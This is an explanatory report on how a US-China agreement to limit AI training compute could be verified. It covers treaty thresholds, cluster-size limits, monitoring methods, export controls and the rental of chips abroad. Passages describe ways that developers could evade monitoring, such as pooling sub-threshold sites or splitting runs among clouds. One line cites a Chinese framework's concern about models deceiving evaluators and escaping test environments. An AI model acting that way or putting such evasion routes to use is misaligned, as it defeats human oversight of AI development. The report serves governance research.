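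Military sites would be harder to check. Inspectors would have to know where the chips were, guard the cables and search for hidden connections, all of which an army has good reason to refuse. Even the hashes could warn a rival that an operation was about to begin, if they showed a sudden increase in traffic. For a re-run, the army would have to send its data and programs to a building that its main rival had helped to design.

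Harack and colleagues suggest research into a possible compromise in which governments put AI chips and monitoring equipment in containers that an army could move to secret locations. Inspectors might examine a container before it left, but they would need a way to trust its records while it was out of sight. Harack and colleagues also advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment. They are least hopeful about AI inside weapons, where they expect verification to remain "limited" even after five years of work.

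The treaty could instead exempt a fixed amount of military computing power. Inspectors would count the exempt chips without asking what they were used for, which would protect military secrets but leave room for a forbidden training run. By the first section's arithmetic, 50,000 exempt H100-equivalents could complete the example run in 180 days, and the exemption would have to be below 1,000 to give the hundredfold delay that Scher and Thiergart want. An army that wanted to run large AI models on its own secure computers would probably ask for many more, so the two governments would have to negotiate how large a secret training run to risk.

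## Where draft treaties draw the line between permitted and forbidden computing

The two governments would have to agree on other numbers besides the size of an exemption for military chips. Many more AI chips do civilian work, and their owners would need to know what they may do freely, what they may do under supervision and what they may not do at all. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley wrote such rules out article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task, because they think it could cause human extinction.

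### What the rule can refer to

A treaty can draw its line at a type of chip, the size of a cluster, the total FLOP in a training run, a kind of work, or what a finished model can do. The choice affects who can carry on as before and how much inspectors need to see:

| Line | What civilians keep | What inspectors must see |
|---|---|---|
| Type of chip | All computers without the listed chips | Chips and sales records |
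| Size of cluster | Small groups of AI chips, for any purpose | Where the chips are and how they are connected |
| Total FLOP | All inference, and smaller training runs | How much computation went into each model, at every site |
| Kind of work | Running existing models | What the chips are doing at all times |
| Tested capability | Any model that passes, however large | The finished model, and proof that it is the one in use |

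Rules about hardware are the easiest to check, but they stop harmless and dangerous work alike. A rule about capability would target the danger most directly, and Scher and colleagues would prefer one, but they say nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. If inspectors tested the finished model and found it dangerous, the developer might already have copied it. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of testing models is at an early stage, so a model that passed might still be dangerous.

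Total FLOP is a compromise, since a developer can estimate it before training begins and it is roughly related to capability. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. But Ansari points out that such laws rely on developers' own figures, which no government has an independent technical way to check. A developer could also divide a run among several cloud companies, each of which would see only its own billing records.

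Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared give thresholds for training. They are the MIRI draft and three proposals from 2025, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. The last column of the table below uses the first section's assumptions, under which 100,000 H100s do 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second.

| Proposal | Supervision or licence above | Ban above | Time for 100,000 H100s to reach the ban |
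|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none given | 10^25 FLOP | 3 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 290 days |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 290 days |

The strictest ban has a compute threshold a thousand times lower than the loosest two. The example run in the first section, at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, would be illegal under the first two proposals and would need a licence under the other two. The thresholds also imply very different inspections. Nuclear inspectors can leave months between visits, but under the MIRI draft a large, lawful data centre could be used to break the ban overnight, so it would need continuous monitoring.

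### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement run by a coalition led by the United States and China. Anyone could train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without telling the coalition. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need prior approval, and training with more than 10^24 would be illegal. They set this upper limit below the state of the art to leave a margin for better algorithms. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train V3, which came out in December 2024.

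The draft sets a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP on any further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The coalition could not stop people from using these models, but it could try to stop them from making large improvements. The draft's definition of a training run covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other process that optimises a model's parameters. It therefore seems to include the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning, which would be hard to distinguish with power meters from the answers it writes for customers.

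In the supervised band, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer loses much of the secrecy that the last section's methods try to preserve. The developer must give the coalition's staff access to all the training code and data, although the staff may not take copies away. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. The developer may use only techniques from an approved list and must hand over the model on request. A German hospital that wanted to train a large diagnostic model on its patients' records would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors. The coalition could exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work it considers safe, and these exemptions could also allow runs above the ban's threshold.

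A second set of rules covers the chips. Any group of chips with more speed or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, work on jobs together, or are in servers whose links carry more than 25 billion bits a second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Owners would have to update their register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the coalition certified its destruction.

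Scher and colleagues chose 16 to fit the training thresholds. They assume the chips run at half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Sixteen H100s would then need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An owner of undeclared chips could therefore easily cross the lower threshold, but breaking the ban would be impractical.

Inside the monitored facilities, owners could run existing AI models, do work unrelated to AI and train models within the limits. The owner bears the burden of proof and must switch the chips off if the coalition cannot be confident that they are being used within the rules. Classifiers and network taps are still in laboratory tests and pilots, so for some time the coalition would have to rely mainly on inspectors with constant physical access. By the draft's estimate, chips secure enough for remote monitoring would take another two to five years to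 develop.

They believe their agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when they wrote it, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They also think governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it, and they call many of their numbers guesses. They think states could verifiably gather most AI chips into monitored sites, but they expect the 16-chip threshold to be hard to enforce because clusters of fewer than about 100 chips are hard to find.

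That last difficulty seems more serious than Scher and colleagues suggest. The line is about 600 times smaller than the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find, so enforcement would depend on each country's own police, tax records and reporting laws. These work well on a hospital that wants to obey the law, but badly when the government itself is hiding chips from its rival. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could deliberately undermine its own search, and would rely on intelligence agencies and challenge inspections to catch it.

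### Who falls above and below the lines

In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, which Scher and colleagues take as evidence that hobbyists and ordinary consumers would hardly notice the rule. For most people this is right, but some of the cases near the line are surprising:

| Example | H100-equivalents | Position under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gamer with one RTX 4090 | 0.33 | Free of the rules on clusters |
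| University laboratory with one server of eight H100s | 8 | No monitoring, but approval needed for a training run of more than about 15 days |
| Gaming café with 50 RTX 4090s | 17 | Probably has to declare its computers |
| Hospital with three servers of eight H100s | 24 | Has to declare its chips and perhaps move them |
| Cloud company with 10,000 H100s | 10,000 | Keeps its chips in place, with inspectors on site |
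| Weather service with a supercomputer | varies | Has to declare it, even if it never runs AI |

The café is on the list because the draft counts any hardware that someone could effectively repurpose for AI. The weather service is there because the draft's examples of covered clusters include "every supercomputer". An exemption could cover both, but someone would have to check that the exempt machines were used only for exempt work.

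As chips improve, smaller civilian clusters will also cross the threshold. Nvidia's 2026 chips each have nearly the computing power of four H100s, so five of them would exceed it. A university that replaced its eight old chips with eight new ones would go from no monitoring to full monitoring, even if its research stayed the same.

The number of sites each line would affect is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100. Most of these data centres contain no AI chips. Even so, a line at 10,000 H100-equivalents would probably affect hundreds of sites, run by companies with legal departments. A line at 16 could easily affect thousands, many of them run by hospitals, universities and small firms.

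Many of these sites mix AI chips with other computers. The draft asks countries to avoid this where they can, much as the START I treaty kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites. It acknowledges that separation is not strictly necessary and might cost some owners more than monitoring a mixed building. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it over the internet, as cloud customers already do. This would be a modest inconvenience for a design studio but a larger one for a hospital that keeps its computers on the premises to protect patients' records.

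Intelligence agencies and armies may have computers that exceed the threshold but are unrelated to AI. For these, the draft allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors, though Scher and colleagues warn that other countries might consider this unfair. The coalition could also limit which number formats a machine may use. A supercomputer restricted to 64-bit arithmetic could still run climate simulations but would be poor at training AI, so inspectors would have less to check.

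### Excluding machines before checking them

Aaron Scher, a lead author of the MIRI draft, had earlier proposed a more flexible approach with Lisa Thiergart. They leave the training threshold open and divide verification into two steps. Inspectors first exclude every machine that could not support a large training run, because it has the wrong kind of chips or too few of them. Then they check that nobody is using the remaining machines for such a run.

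For the first step, Scher and Thiergart borrow the definition of an AI chip from US export controls, which leaves out most gaming cards and ordinary processors. But the RTX 4090 scores high enough to count as an AI chip, so inspectors could exclude the café only for having too few chips. The MIRI draft instead counts the power of any chips that could do AI work, on the grounds that there is no clear boundary between AI chips and other chips. The export-control definition would not cover someone who pools thousands of less powerful gaming cards, though Scher and Thiergart expect informants or intelligence agencies to notice that. The MIRI approach would cover those cards, but it would also bring in people who have no interest in AI.

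The second step could use re-runs, power meters or secure hardware, but Scher and Thiergart are particularly hopeful about a simpler method, limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors would divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips. The chips in a pod could exchange data quickly with each other but only very slowly with anything outside. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras without seeing any programs or data.

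This works because serving a chatbot needs much less communication than training does. If each of the pod's 128 chips writes 2,000 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, the pod sends out about a million bytes a second. To take part in a larger training run for a model with 70 billion parameters, the pod would also have to send out its proposed adjustments, which come to 140 billion bytes at two bytes per parameter. At a million bytes a second, one exchange would take almost 39 hours, whereas the training runs described earlier made one about every second.

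This method would give civilian users less flexibility. A pod limited to text could not efficiently generate images or video, which take up far more data, and developers could not use it for lawful training that needed more than 128 chips. Pods of this size could also enforce only a high threshold, not the MIRI draft's. At the speed that draft assumes, a pod of 128 H100s would need nearly 80 years to complete the first section's example run by itself, but only about three months to reach the draft's threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

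In the first step, inspectors could also exclude chips that can run models but not train them, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing inference chips are limited enough. They think suitable chips would take at least two years to develop and test, and that a capable government might still get around the restriction, for example by moving some of the calculations to other chips.

### Why a fixed line loses force

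A threshold limits the compute used to train a model, which is only an indirect measure of how dangerous the model is. Over time, better algorithms and training data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP can achieve what previously took 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer could then build a model that the treaty was meant to prevent without breaking the treaty.

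Threefold is at the low end of current estimates. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. (Barnett is also an author of the MIRI draft.) *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models that reached the same capability at different times and found yearly reductions in compute of between 2 and 400 times, with a median of around 10. The study itself calls this method quite unreliable because it had so few models to compare. The consequences for a treaty differ enormously:

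| Yearly improvement | What 10^24 FLOP matches after two years | Time until 10^24 FLOP matches the example run of 3 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10^24 | 5.2 years |
| 10 times | 10^26 | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.4 years |

The table assumes steady progress, which may be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the move from an older type of neural network to the transformer, which current language models use. Under a treaty, progress might therefore be slow for several years and then jump suddenly, giving inspectors no time to adjust.

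The same study offers some reassurance about small projects, because owners of small clusters will gain less from new algorithms than the headline figures imply if the benefits depend on scale. An earlier estimate put the total gain over a decade at 22,000 times, but the study suggests that it could be as little as 20 times for runs of only 10^16 FLOP. However, a single H100 could do 10^16 FLOP in about ten seconds, so this is weak evidence about runs of 10^22 or 10^24 FLOP.

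Domestic laws face pressure to raise their thresholds. Developers use more compute for their best models every year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more companies, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European one to 10^26 FLOP. Raising it makes sense for a law meant to supervise only the leading models of the day, but a treaty meant to keep anyone from developing a particular capability would have to lower its threshold.

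A limit on training FLOP also doesn't count inference, which can make a model more capable without further training. Barnett notes that very large-scale inference may need large clusters, which would already be monitored. But training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single copy can run on a few. If a model was already dangerous when the agreement began, a training threshold would come too late, and inspectors would have to watch small clusters as well. Having the owner delete the model would not remove that need, since the largest downloadable models take up only about a terabyte and nobody could prove that every copy was gone.

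The MIRI draft allows inference on existing models because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that these models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Companies have since released much more capable models, so negotiators would have to reassess this. If they decided that some models were too dangerous to run freely, inspectors or their software would need to know what people were asking those models to do, which would be a different kind of burden on civilians.

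Distributed training, which spreads a run over several sites, weakens the distinction between large and small clusters. Scher and Thiergart warn that this could shrink the group of machines that inspectors can safely exclude. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that a developer could exceed the draft's training threshold by pooling sites that are each below its limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and recommends limiting unregistered clusters by memory as well as speed. Barnett mentions other responses, including lowering the limit on cluster size and asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. A lower limit would cover more small owners, and looking for suspicious transfers would mean monitoring the traffic of people who own no AI chips.

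### Lowering the line, restricting research or buying time

The most direct way to respond to improving algorithms is to lower the thresholds. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the coalition's technical body could do this immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the coalition would have to cut the cluster limit from 16 H100-equivalents to about 5 after one year and fewer than 2 after two years to hold capability constant. After three and a half years, the limit would be down to about the computing power of a single RTX 4090. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the limit would fall that far in about 20 months.

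This reply can therefore work for a few years at most before inspectors need to look inside people's homes. Scher and colleagues reject such inspections on moral grounds and doubt they are even possible. Long before then, each reduction would bring thousands of new owners under the rules, and a business could not be sure that computers it bought lawfully one year would still be legal to use unsupervised the next.

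For this reason the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Some of this research would be illegal, and countries could not fund, publish or teach it. The rest would continue under supervision. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain free as long as it did not advance general abilities. To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations.

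Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because they estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and relevant hardware companies employ around a million. Knowledge is also harder to count than chips, and a government that would not let inspectors into a military data centre might not let them into a secret research programme either. Barnett adds that rules for human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

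Research on algorithms is dual-use, like the chips. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) says distributed training is worth studying partly because much of the world's useful data is private, and many owners cannot or will not bear the cost of collecting it in one place. Two hospitals, for example, might want to train a model together without sharing patient records. The same methods could also help a developer avoid the limit on cluster size. Similarly, a ban on designing more efficient AI chips would make hidden clusters easier to find, but every lawful data centre would have to keep using more electricity than necessary.

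A more modest aim is to delay dangerous models and give governments some warning. Scher and Thiergart suggest that limits on training could slow an international race and leave more time for safety work. They also observe that, however good the algorithms are at the time, whoever has the most compute will tend to have the most capable models. A treaty that covers only the leading models could therefore set a high compute threshold and require monitoring of just a few large operators.

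The proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre are closer to this approach. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, they require supervision above 10^17 and 10^18 operations a second respectively, or roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s, so the café, the hospital and most university laboratories would be exempt. They also cap speed at 10^19 and 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running continuously at the cap would reach the ban at 10^27 FLOP in about three years under the first proposal and four months under the second. Inspectors would have that long to respond if they noticed the run when it began and the developer did not combine several clusters.

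The delay that a ban provides also depends on how quickly algorithms improve:

Delay in years = log(compute needed today ÷ compute allowed) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

If a dangerous model would take ten times the permitted compute today, the ban would delay it by 2.1 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, one year if it improves tenfold, and about seven months if it improves sixtyfold. The delay might be longer, because developers could no longer test new algorithms in the largest training runs.

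## Chip trade and the talks between Washington and Beijing

A limit on training can delay dangerous models only if the United States and China agree to one, and they would be negotiating over chips that they also trade. AI chips are a valuable American export, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union never sold each other the missiles that their inspectors counted. Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, cite an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year. Washington can also withhold chips to put pressure on Beijing. Both governments expect AI to bring economic growth and military strength.

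How much trade a treaty would disrupt depends on its main rule. A cap on the number of chips would directly reduce sales, whereas a ban on large training runs would let companies keep buying chips for other uses. Chipmakers would probably object less to the ban, but it is harder to verify.

### What the two governments have agreed

Agreements between the two countries on AI have been modest and slow to reach. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi stated that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone would disagree with that, but the statement took more than a year to negotiate, according to Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk*.

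Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in Beijing in May 2026, and again when Xi visited the White House in September. War on the Rocks (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of the September meeting. The American account announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The Chinese account said that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse, and that AI must stay under human control.

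Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent planned to talk to Vice Premier He Lifeng about safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and an emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), which also reported that earlier talks had produced few tangible results. On 20 November Bessent said on television that the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

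The evidence for this understanding is Bessent's account, not a written statement, so nobody outside the talks can tell what it commits either side to. The word "major" could exclude most operations, and an officer who approves a computer's recommendation in two seconds might count as involved. Counting chips or measuring their power use would not help an inspector check compliance.

None of these agreements limits AI development or provides for verification. War on the Rocks compares the September arrangements to confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and President Obama used it in 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the American election. But a channel is useful only if both sides answer. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, recalls that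 when a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line and the Chinese military did not connect the call. A treaty would need a reliable channel so that inspectors who find an anomaly in a data centre can ask for an explanation.

### What each government thinks about slowing down

The pressure for a slowdown in 2026 came mainly from inside American AI companies. In a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", their employees asked for "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, dates the request to 28 July and says such tools are often called verification technologies. Amodo builds them, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. By mid-September the letter had nearly 1,400 signatures, and the heads of several AI companies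 had also called for slower development.

China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the calls as "fearmongering". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) attribute this partly to China's opposition to any American attempt to contain its economy. Singer thinks China's position could change if Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risks in their own models.

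Chinese regulators already recognise some of the risks that worry American developers. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao describes a Chinese safety framework that mentions models improving themselves, deceiving their evaluators and escaping from test environments. The framework is only guidance. China's binding rules let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, but they apply when a company offers an AI service to the public, and they don't give outside evaluators ongoing access to laboratories. A secret training run for the army or for a company's own use could therefore fall outside these inspections.

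The American government is no keener. Leicht says that Trump has indicated he is not interested in pacing, and Bessent argued after the Shenzhen summit that keeping American laboratories in the lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. At the end of 2026, then, neither government wanted the kind of limit that would need verification. Research on verification could still be worthwhile, because the equipment may take years to develop and either government might change its mind before it is ready. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent".

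### Licensed chips that few companies bought

American policy on selling chips has changed more often than policy on AI safety. In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 to China, and from January 2026 officials considered licences case by case. Esposito and Sergi list three conditions: an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, shipments to China may not exceed half of Nvidia's domestic sales, and the US Treasury collects a 25 per cent tariff.

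*Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, a Tech Trenches newsletter article that cites Reuters, says that by May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. Together they could buy as many as 750,000 chips, each with the arithmetic speed of an H100. That is more computing power than smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's central estimate. But Nvidia had not shipped any of the licensed chips by May.

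Chinese companies seem to have wanted H200s at first, since Esposito and Sergi mention reports that they had ordered more than two million. But Beijing told the companies to pause their orders and steered them towards Chinese chips. In November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" and attributed it to China's efforts to build its own supply.

This is a missed opportunity for a treaty. A licensed H200 would be one of the easiest chips in China to account for, because it would have passed through an American laboratory and its licence would name the buyer. A smuggled chip or one made by Huawei leaves no such record abroad. However, good records may also deter buyers. Esposito and Sergi report friction over Nvidia's ability to track its hardware, and the location checks researchers propose for a treaty would require a similar ability. China might accept tracking that it helped design and that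 also covered American chips, but it has less reason to accept tracking that comes from a rival's export policy.

Trade talks have also influenced when Washington tightens its controls. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that the administration held back new export controls after Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting a truce in the trade war. In February 2026 the administration paused several other technology restrictions before Trump's planned visit to China, according to Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026). Congress, meanwhile, is considering a bill to tighten controls. The AI Overwatch Act, which a House committee advanced in January, would give both chambers 30 days to review and potentially block chip licences, and would forbid sales of anything more powerful than the H200. If it became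 law, a president could not reliably promise China better chips in exchange for inspections.

### Chips in one country, users in another

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip may still be able to rent one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that remote access generally means using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre without receiving the hardware. A developer in Beijing might send its program and data over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there on chips that never enter China, and download the finished parameters.

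Suppose that the data centre belongs to a company in Singapore. Each record that a verifier might consult would be accurate, and most of them would miss the developer:

| Record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's sales ledger | A buyer in Singapore |
| Chip registry | An owner in Singapore |
| Location check | A building in Malaysia |
| Power meter | Probably a training run |
| Rental contract | A customer, who may be renting for someone else |

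Only the rental contract could link the chips to Beijing. In most arms control, a weapon's location is good evidence of who controls it, because a government controls the missiles on its own bases. With rented chips, the person giving the instructions can be on another continent, and another customer can take over the same chips an hour later.

The business of renting AI chips to Chinese companies grew partly because the export rules were unclear. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that an October 2023 rule restricted shipments to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not specify whether renting out the chips counted. The Bureau of Industry and Security had earlier advised that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American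 AI chips.

The Bureau's rule of 16 November 2026 now covers rentals of more than about 750 H100s to Chinese companies. It counts the combined capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources or jobs, so an operator cannot avoid the rule simply by dividing work between connected sites. The Vanguard USA reports that operators already serving such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting requirements. In the Bureau's view, renting to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023, though many operators probably did not know that the Bureau held this view.

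A treaty would need a different solution, because China can't learn from an American licence what American companies are training. The two governments could each take responsibility for their own companies' training runs anywhere in the world. But an agreement between Washington and Beijing would give inspectors no right to enter a data centre in Malaysia, so countries that host large data centres would have to join or at least cooperate. Malaysia may be moving in a helpful direction. According to The Vanguard USA, its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

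### Do chip controls bring a treaty closer?

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both sides. Chips are an obvious way to apply this pressure, since Tech Trenches describes looser export controls as China's clearest request before the September summit.

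For this to work, China must need what the United States can withhold. Weak demand for H200s suggests that it does not, but smuggling and overseas rental suggest that its companies do. China must also believe that an agreement would bring relief from the controls, since otherwise it would gain nothing by signing. Many American supporters of controls want to preserve a lead indefinitely, which Salib thinks China will refuse to accept. Even a fairly permissive proposal, AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, would maintain a fixed American advantage by tying the quality of exported chips to that of China's own.

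Kimmel, a former US diplomat, is sceptical for a related reason. Beijing may see treaty proposals as a covert way to contain China and hesitate to offer the openness that arms control needs. Kimmel sees a parallel in nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating while it is behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* expresses doubt that Beijing would keep robust commitments on AI safety. If so, pressure might lead China to sign a treaty but not comply with it, which would make verification more important.

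Nvidia's Huang and others have argued that tighter controls hasten China's move to its own chips and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says that the Biden administration's controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that this drive began long before the United States restricted AI chips. The controls may still have sped up a policy that China would have pursued anyway.

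Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how different policies would affect the American lead. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad:

| American policy | Lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
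| Chinese companies rent through American cloud providers | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls on rental, smuggling and H200 sales | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls give the United States the larger lead in either column. But if strict controls caused Chinese production to grow quickly, the bottom right figure should be compared with the slow-growth figure in the row above. Both are five times, so the controls would not have increased the US lead by 2030. The value of the controls therefore depends heavily on how much they change China's behaviour, which is disputed.

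ChinaTalk's earlier estimate gave Chinese users 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including about a million rented abroad and 460,000 legally imported. The foreign companies that sold or rented out those chips, about half the total, would have records that could help a verifier count them. If Chinese companies replaced the chips they rent abroad with chips made in China, the share with good foreign records would fall to about a sixth. This would take time, because a million H100-equivalents is more than Huawei's whole expected output for 2026. The November rule probably reduces the computing power available to Chinese developers in the short run, but it could eventually move their work to chips and data centres that only China can open to inspectors.

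*The Jensen Huang Panic*, a column in the Hindustan Times, defends overseas rental, arguing that it drew customers away from Chinese chip factories and gave the United States a chance to see the data going in and out. The column offers no evidence that anyone looked. Still, inspectors would probably find it easier to get into a rented data hall in Malaysia than into one in Inner Mongolia.

### Slowing down without an agreement

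Some advocates of slower development also want tight controls because they think the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. Rhodium Group attributes this view to Anthropic, among others. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues instead that the United States could probably slow down on its own and keep its lead.

ChinaTalk's argument starts from how much Chinese developers gain by following American ones. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. ChinaTalk takes this calculation from the think tank IFP, which attributes most of the difference between the expected and actual lead to distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Chinese developers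 also save money by waiting for training data to get cheaper and for Americans to prove that a technique works.

If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to copy it, so the gap between the two countries might hardly change. Such a delay would slow only the release of models, not their development. American companies could also give up some of their computing power. If every doubling of computing power adds the same amount to the lead, a 16-fold advantage worth 13 months works out to a little over three months per doubling. Companies that gave up half their computing power would lose about that much of their lead.

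This is encouraging for a mild slowdown but not for the bans in some draft treaties. The MIRI draft would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP, about 300 times less than the first section's example run. By the same rough rule, a 300-fold cut would mean a delay of more than two years, several times the present lead. Rules that strict would still need China's agreement, and therefore some way to verify that China was complying.

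The estimates are also uncertain. IFP had little evidence on how much distillation helps, and American companies have begun to prevent it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If the safeguards last, Chinese developers will learn less from each release, so delaying releases will slow them down less.

Even a slowdown in one country would need verification, because American companies would want to know that their competitors were also keeping to it. Leicht points out that they would first have to agree on what to limit, such as a model's abilities or the share of computing power that goes into research. Independent evaluators inside each company could then check compliance. Their job would be easier than that of treaty inspectors because they could work under one country's laws and courts, though they would still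 have to protect trade secrets. Their methods might later be useful in an international agreement.

### A joint proposal from Chinese and Western scholars

Officials have not published a plan for verification, but scholars from both sides have begun to discuss one in public. In November 2026, four days after Bessent's interview, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the two countries might check each other's commitments. Its twelve authors include Chinese and Western researchers.

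They begin by turning broad aims into "concrete, checkable claims". For example, "AI must stay under human control" is hard to check, but an inspector would at least know what to measure to check that "no training run at this site exceeded 10^26 FLOP". They then discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they present as complementary. The methods in earlier sections fit roughly under these headings. Inspections and staff interviews are forms of oversight, a successful re-run of a declared job provides proof, and network taps and secure chips are part of the infrastructure.

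Combining the approaches could help with the political problem as well as the technical one. A government that refused to let foreign inspectors into its data centres might accept a sealed device there, while one that distrusted the other's chips might prefer inspectors. Some mechanisms are more developed than others, and Shih and colleagues say that finding practical ones that both governments would accept will require more research, testing, and discussions with public authorities and industry.

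They also consider how the two countries could do that research in a way both trust. Whoever designs a monitoring device is well placed to hide a weakness in it, and neither government is likely to install equipment that only its rival has examined. Joint work is also difficult because American export controls restrict the chips and security methods that engineers would need to share. The two governments may therefore have to negotiate exceptions before their engineers can build anything together.
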